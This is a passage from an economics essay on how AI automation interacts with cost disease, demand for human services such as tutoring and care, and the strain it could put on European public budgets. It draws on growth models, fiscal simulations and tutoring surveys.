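The calculation also keeps the output of all the other tasks the same, as if the half of the workforce whose work AI has taken over had stopped working. If some of these people became electricians, nurses and tutors, the output of these weak links would rise, and GDP would rise by more. The million tutors that a national tutoring programme would need, for example, would be much easier to find if millions of office workers needed jobs.

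Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if machines eventually do 95% of tasks perfectly but can never do the rest, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level. After that, the whole economy behaves like an asymptotically stagnant service, because output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5% of tasks.

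Their simulations add a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% a year by 2030. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In newer figures from Jones's talk, growth in this case reaches 13% by 2040.

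In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% will always need a person. Decades of growth figures could therefore fail to show whether care and teaching will continue to need people.

The paper's historical part rests on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was really half as fast as estimated, machines' estimated lead over people in American business could be as little as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

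Jones's 2026 essay uses history to argue that weak links can hold back growth even when technology improves quickly. Computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, and average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist (2026) suggests that electricity, antibiotics and the internet may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. Jones still thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after AI has removed most of the weak links.

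### Large gains with slow growth

Coey (2025) cautions against taking slow growth as a sign that people have gained little. In his simplest example, an economy makes only houses and code, and people always want them in equal amounts. At first, half of the workers build and half write code. Coding keeps getting faster but building doesn't, so workers move into building and growth fades to zero. By then, nearly everyone is a builder, and people have about twice as many houses as they did at the start.

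Measured growth fades because statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, and spending on code falls towards zero as its price collapses. A society could therefore become far richer while its growth rate looked low. Coey compares this to artificial lighting, where huge improvements barely showed up in GDP. Conversable Economist adds that if AI helped people live decades longer in good health, that might matter more than all the extra output.

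How much richer people get depends on the same elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use. In the house example that elasticity is zero, and people end up with twice as much of both goods. If it were 0.3, they would be as well off as if they had about 2.7 times as much of both, and if it were 0.75, 16 times as much. So Coey is right that slow growth is compatible with large gains, but the gains are very large only if people are fairly willing to accept more code in place of houses.

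He also points out that inventions can change the elasticity. Recordings did this for live quartets, and AI tutors and therapists are attempts to do the same for personal services. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists things that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. In the model, new ideas help with all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it pays most. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI, and it extrapolates from decades of data that contain little of the past few years' progress.

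His point about bottlenecks applies to the humanoid robot that Japanese researchers are building for care homes. At its expected price, the robot would pay for itself over ten years if it did a quarter of one carer's work. If cost disease doubled carers' pay, it would need to do only an eighth. As cost disease raises the pay of service workers, it therefore becomes more profitable to invent machines that can do their work.

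The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade. He predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at all of Jones's weak links that growth depends on. He allows that dementia care may be an exception, since the economy can grow quickly without automating it. Where care still needed human workers, its price would depend on how many people wanted the jobs. If robots had taken most other jobs, care might be cheap even with as many workers as ever.

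As of late 2026, AI is quickly removing cognitive weak links. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. Jones writes that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, but AI may soon do that too. At least for work done at a computer, progress looks more like the faster simulation than the slower one. However, the physical tasks in a nursery or a nursing home have hardly changed, and most businesses don't use AI yet.

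### Why richer people may buy more of other people's time

Imas argues that personal services will also grow, even if machines could do much of the work, because people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector as they get richer. This sector covers goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and child care as well as art and restaurants, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in these categories.

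This income effect is separate from cost disease, which works through prices. Suppose a family buys 20 hours of tutoring a year at $50 an hour. The economy then becomes twice as productive, doubling both the family's income and the tutor's pay. Assume, for illustration, that doubling income multiplies the hours a family wants by 2.8, and doubling the price cuts them by 30%.

| What changes | Price per hour | Hours | Spending |
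|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Only income doubles | $50 | 57 | $2,830 |
| Only the price doubles | $100 | 14 | $1,410 |
| Both | $100 | 40 | $4,000 |

If AI ended cost disease and kept the price at $50, this family would still spend almost three times as much as before.

Historically, the income effect has been larger than the price effect. In a 2021 study cited by Imas, Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated that rising incomes account for over 75% of the shift from farming to manufacturing and services, and changing prices for about a quarter. American households in the richest fifth spend 4.3 times as much overall as those in the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much higher for eating out, entertainment and education.

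Imas even welcomes cost disease, arguing that if AI makes other goods cheap and leaves human services expensive, people will find jobs in those services. Rising pay for nurses may still strain public budgets, even though nurses benefit from it.

In the comments on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor households today doesn't show what everyone will buy once they are rich. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, when the rich already spent more than the poor on human performers, yet almost none of our spending now goes to such performers. He says new inventions gave people other things to buy. This argument is good for musicians but weaker for doctors and teachers, whose services take up a far larger share of national spending than they once did.

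### A human, or only the result

Imas's experiments concern goods that people value partly because others can't have them. He and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product once they learned that some others wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas suggests that anything AI makes feels reproducible. He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided that this was a mistake, and hired more baristas.

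Few parents hire a maths tutor to own something rare. To find out whether they value having a human tutor or only want better marks, researchers would have to offer them human and AI tutors that produced the same results and see who paid extra for the human. Imas's experiments don't make this comparison. Rich families' high spending on education isn't good evidence either, since much of it pays for admission and degrees, and they may hire human tutors because those tutors raise marks.

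Students don't seem to mind learning from software, since those at Harvard and Middlebury liked working with AI. Younger pupils ignored Khanmigo because they had nobody to make them work, so they needed an adult as a means to a result. If software could motivate children as well as Alpha School's guides do, some of the school's parents would probably stop paying for the guides.

Competition for university places could still keep human tutors in demand. Once every applicant has a good AI tutor, a family that wants an advantage has to buy something else, such as a few hours a week with an excellent teacher. This is closer to the exclusivity in Imas's experiments, although the family wants the advantage more than the teacher's company.

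Patients want human contact more in some parts of medicine than in others. Someone renewing a blood pressure prescription wants the tablets. Even therapy may not always need a person, since users of the chatbot Therabot reported a bond with it. Wong's best counterexample is a clinician who has helped many patients through terrible news, because part of the comfort she gives comes from that experience. Wong also scored 746 occupations on how much they involve caring for and dealing with people. Nurses and elementary teachers score highly on this and on exposure to AI, so AI can take over many of their tasks without removing the contact that patients and children may want.

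But most medical spending is meant to help people recover. If recovery is mainly what patients want, they will spend their extra money on whatever works best as they get richer, including drugs and machines that need very little of anyone's time.

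## Tax-funded services and unequal access to human attention

A family that hires a private tutor decides how much to spend and pays out of its own income, but governments fund most schooling, and in much of Europe most care, through taxes and decide how much to provide. A country can therefore be rich enough to pay for more expensive lessons and still not buy them, because the government must first raise the money. European governments mostly tax wages more heavily than income from capital, such as profits and rents, so raising it gets harder if AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines.

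*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI affects the pressure on public budgets. Its model economy has a market sector and a public sector that provides schooling, health care and other services free of charge. Work in each sector consists of many tasks, some of which machines do more cheaply than people. AI increases the number of tasks machines can do. Firms can rent as many machines as they like at a fixed world price. The number of workers is fixed and everyone has a job, so a worker whose task goes to a machine moves to other work.

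### The budget in the model

The government's deficit, leaving out interest on its debt, is

deficit = spending on public services − taxes on wages − taxes on capital income − taxes on private consumption − everything else in the budget

Each item is a share of value added, the total value the economy produces. "Everything else" combines other taxes with pensions and other spending, and is assumed to grow at the same rate as the economy.

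Spencer Bastani and colleagues fitted the model to EU data for 2023. Public services made up 18.3% of value added, and employees' pay made up 51.9%. Governments took 37.0% of wages and 19.6% of capital income in tax, so they lose €17.40 in revenue when €100 of income moves from workers to owners of capital.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over a further 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task costs 20% less at first. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. A 5-point shift is about the size of the fall in workers' share of company income worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

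The effect on the budget depends on how much the government provides. If public services grow with demand, output rises by 12% and the deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added. The increase in the deficit is about two thirds of the extra spending that the European Commission expects an ageing population to require between 2022 and 2070. If the government freezes the quantity of services instead, output rises by 14% and the deficit falls by 1.54 percentage points, but people get no more teaching or care while consuming 17% more of everything else.

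### Why cost disease adds so little

Taxes account for 0.79 of the 0.87 points. The market sector produces about 82% of value added and public services about 18%, so automation moves about 4.55 points of income from workers to capital (82% × 5 + 18% × 2.5). Each point moved costs the budget 0.174 points, for a total of about 0.79.

Cost disease adds only 0.09 points to public services' share of the economy. It comes from rising pay, and in this scenario wages rise by only 2.8% while capital income rises by 23%. Public services therefore become only 1.5% more expensive relative to other goods, and people respond by wanting slightly fewer of them for each euro they spend on other things.

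Cost disease has little effect because teachers' pay hardly rises, which keeps lessons cheap. But other workers' pay hardly rises either, and this hurts the budget because wages are what governments tax most. If AI made workers more productive instead of replacing them, wages would rise further and cost disease would be stronger, but workers would keep their share of income in each sector. In that version of the model, the deficit rises when the productivity gains go to workers in the market sector and falls when they go to teachers and doctors.

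### Why automating public services doesn't close the gap

In the model, more automation in schools and hospitals makes the deficit slightly worse if services follow demand. The table holds the market sector's shift at 5 points and varies the shift in public services. The deficit figures are changes in points of value added, and some sums differ slightly because of rounding.

| Extra tasks automated in public services | From spending | From taxes | Deficit if services follow demand | Deficit if services are frozen | Growth in services that leaves the deficit unchanged |
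|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.12 | +0.70 | +0.83 | −1.29 | 6.0% |
| 2.5% | +0.09 | +0.79 | +0.87 | −1.54 | 7.3% |
| 5% | +0.05 | +0.87 | +0.92 | −1.78 | 8.6% |

Public automation does weaken cost disease, as the spending column shows. But in this model the market sector determines wages, so automating a hospital's paperwork doesn't change anyone's pay. The clerks move to other jobs and the economy produces more, but all the extra income goes to the owners of machines, who pay the lower tax rate. People also want more services as the economy gets richer. Even when machines take over 10% more of the tasks in public services and 5% in the market sector, the deficit rises by 1.01 points.

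Governments still have a reason to automate, because automation improves the budget for any given amount of teaching and care. If public services automate as fast as the market sector, governments can provide 8.6% more services without a bigger deficit, compared with only 6.0% more if public services don't automate at all (last column). The deficit in the "follow demand" column gets worse with automation because the government also provides more services, 13.0% more instead of 9.7%.

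### What the result depends on

The gap between the two tax rates matters most. Luxembourg has a gap of about 7 points and its benchmark deficit rises by 0.41 points, while Slovakia has a gap of about 29 points and its benchmark deficit rises by 1.43 points. Automating public services reduces the rise only in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which have the smallest gaps, and the reduction is slight.

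Slower growth in cash benefits such as pensions could cancel the rise in the deficit. EU governments pay out 17.6% of value added in these benefits, which the model assumes grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, their share of value added would fall by about 2.0 points, and if they rose with wages, it would fall by 1.5. Either fall is larger than the 0.87-point rise in the deficit. In effect, pensioners would be paying for the teachers, since their pensions would grow by at most 2.8% while the economy grew by 12%.

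Foreign ownership of the machines could make the deficit much bigger. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, and countries tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points even if services are frozen. If governments instead tax that capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when they are frozen. The foreign-ownership case is realistic for Europe if companies elsewhere own the AI systems that take over its tasks.

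If the number of machines can't grow, they become more expensive to rent, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and wages fall by about 9%. The deficit still rises in one case and falls in the other, but by less (0.47 and 0.34 points). The model assumes that nobody loses a job permanently. Lasting unemployment would cut tax receipts and add to benefit spending.

Finally, the model assumes that demand for public services grows only in proportion to income. Imas expects people to spend a growing share on human services as they get richer, which would add to the deficit. Economists have long argued about Wagner's law, the claim that government spending takes up a growing share of income as people get richer. *Growth of public consumption* (2018) calls that debate "far from being resolved" and cites a 2011 study of Austria that found no support for the law.

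### Two more hopeful models

Earlier work on cost disease and the welfare state was more reassuring. In Andersen's model in *Does the public sector implode from Baumol's cost disease?* (2016), public spending stays a constant share of the economy at a fixed tax rate, however productive manufacturing becomes.

Suppose 30 of every 100 workers teach or nurse, and the other 70 make lamps. Everyone earns $20 an hour, and a 30% tax on all wages pays for the teachers and nurses. If lamp makers become twice as productive and all wages double, the teachers and nurses cost twice as much, but the same 30% tax also brings in twice as much. The government can keep all 30 without raising the rate.

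If people also want twice as much teaching and nursing, that takes 60 workers, and the tax rate has to rise to 60%. But a worker now keeps $16 of the $40 earned in an hour, compared with $14 of $20 before. Lamps still cost the same, so an extra hour of work buys more than it used to.

Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, proved a more general version, with people who differ in earning ability and a tax that can vary with income. In their model, the government raises taxes at every income level by just enough to cancel each person's gain from higher pay, so everyone is as well off as before and works as much. The extra revenue always exceeds the extra cost of the existing services, because all incomes have grown and those services are only part of the economy. The government could spend the surplus on better services or return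 it in lower taxes. Andersen and Kreiner accept that real tax systems may not be flexible enough to do this.

Both models leave out capital, so all the gains from productivity go to workers and can be taxed as income. In the scenario with AI, output grows by 12% but wages by only 2.8%, so a tax on wages would collect little of the gain. Andersen and Kreiner's main point still seems right, because a country that produces 12% more can afford its current teachers and more. But its government would have to get much of the money from owners of capital, who can often move their capital abroad.

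If governments don't raise taxes to cover the rising costs of public services, they have to charge fees or let those services shrink as a share of the economy. In *Sustainable Social Spending and Stagnant Public Services*, van der Ploeg (2007) concludes that a more productive market sector leads to higher taxes and more public employees when private goods are poor substitutes for public services, taxes don't discourage work, and there are few dependents to support. Otherwise the result is "private affluence and public squalor". An AI tutor is meant to be a good private substitute for part of a public service, so the better it gets, the less reason families may have to vote for the taxes that pay for human teachers.

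### Who could buy more of other people's time

Spencer Bastani and colleagues point out that people may spend privately on services when governments don't meet demand. Their model treats all households as one, so it doesn't show which families would buy the extra tutoring and care. But its figures for wages and capital income allow a rough estimate.

In the benchmark scenario, an hour of a tutor's time costs 2.8% more, because tutors' pay rises with everyone else's. A family that lives on wages can buy as many hours as before. A family that lives on capital, and has invested in its share of the new machines, has 23% more income and can buy about 20% more hours. The result is nearly the same if the number of machines can't grow. Wages then fall by 9.4% and the return on capital rises by about 9%, so owners can buy about 20% more of other people's time without investing anything. In both cases,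 workers can buy as many hours as before, but tutors and carers would spend more of their time on people who own capital.

Richer families already use private tutoring somewhat more than poorer ones. *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), a survey by the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, found that 29% of secondary pupils in England and Wales had had a private tutor at some point, up from 18% twenty years earlier. The share was 30% in the best-off households and 23% in the worst-off. The survey leaves out private schools and counts a pupil who had two lessons the same as one who had weekly lessons for years, so the gap in hours is probably wider.

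Differences by region and ethnicity are much larger. In London, 45% of pupils had had a tutor, compared with 27% in the rest of England. The figure was 64% for Black pupils, 50% for Asian pupils and 20% for White pupils. In deprived areas, only 10% of White pupils had had a tutor, and Black pupils were more than six times as likely to have had one. Low income is therefore only one reason why families don't use tutors, and a cheaper tutor won't necessarily reach families who have never looked for one.

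Tutoring that schools organise reached 22% of the worst-off pupils and 19% of the best-off, and it went more often to pupils who were falling behind. But in a separate 2025 poll of teachers, 58% of schools had reduced their tutoring since the year before. If public budgets stay tight, tutoring will depend more on parents, and the Sutton Trust warns that its growth risks entrenching a "two-tier system".

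### The case that AI narrows the gap

In the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, socioeconomically advantaged students in its mostly rich member countries scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones (OECD 2026). If 28 points equal a year and a half of schooling, as reported in the press, the gap is about four and a half years. It has narrowed since 2022, but only because advantaged students' results fell.

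PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points. If only disadvantaged pupils got daily human tutoring, and each gained the 0.28 SD that Saga's pupils did, about a third of the gap would close. The 0.06 to 0.08 SD gain from a year with Khanmigo would close less than a tenth. The comparison is rough, since the subjects, ages and tests all differ. No government is going to pay $3,500 to tutor each disadvantaged pupil, but most could afford a $15 licence for each. Poorer pupils gained as much as others in the English Medly trials.

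AI should help most where the alternative is no help at all. In 2025, about four in ten students in OECD countries attended schools whose principals said that a lack of teachers hindered instruction, according to Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026). Principals reported shortages more often in disadvantaged schools than advantaged ones, and in public schools than private ones. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, wants governments to hire more teachers and objects to AI as a "magic solution". But a pupil whose school can't find a physics teacher needs help before it can hire one. In poorer countries the alternative is often worse. The Ghanaian and Nigerian trials compared AI sessions with no extra sessions and found large gains.

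### The case that AI becomes the cheaper tier

Access to AI is already broad. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork. Differences in how pupils use AI may matter more. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for social background, students who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. This doesn't show that AI caused the gap, because struggling pupils may turn to AI more.

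Students who often used AI for learning, and whose schools taught them to judge its answers, did slightly better than those who rarely or never used it. Advantaged students reported such teaching more often, which the OECD sees as a possible new divide. In the Maryland trial, grades fell most among students whose parents had not gone to college, which is weak evidence of a similar divide.

AI tutors have also worked best with an adult in charge, and disadvantaged schools are short of adults. The same software may therefore help least in the schools whose pupils need it most. In Alpha School's model, for example, paying families get software plus well-paid guides, while pupils at the free online school in Arizona get software at home.

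Therapy could split similarly. A public health service under pressure could offer everyone a chatbot and keep its therapists for the most serious cases, while people with money paid for private therapy. For someone who would otherwise wait months, the chatbot might still be an improvement, as Therabot was for its users. There is no such cheap substitute for washing and lifting frail people. If a government freezes the budget for this care while the number of old people grows, each gets fewer hours, and relatives have to pay for the rest or do it themselves.

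Whether AI narrows the gap depends mostly on whether governments keep the adults who run remedial sessions. A government that adds the software to its existing sessions spends very little and probably helps the pupils who are furthest behind. If it removes the adult instead, it saves almost the whole cost of a session but loses the person who gets those pupils to use the software, and richer parents can hire a replacement.
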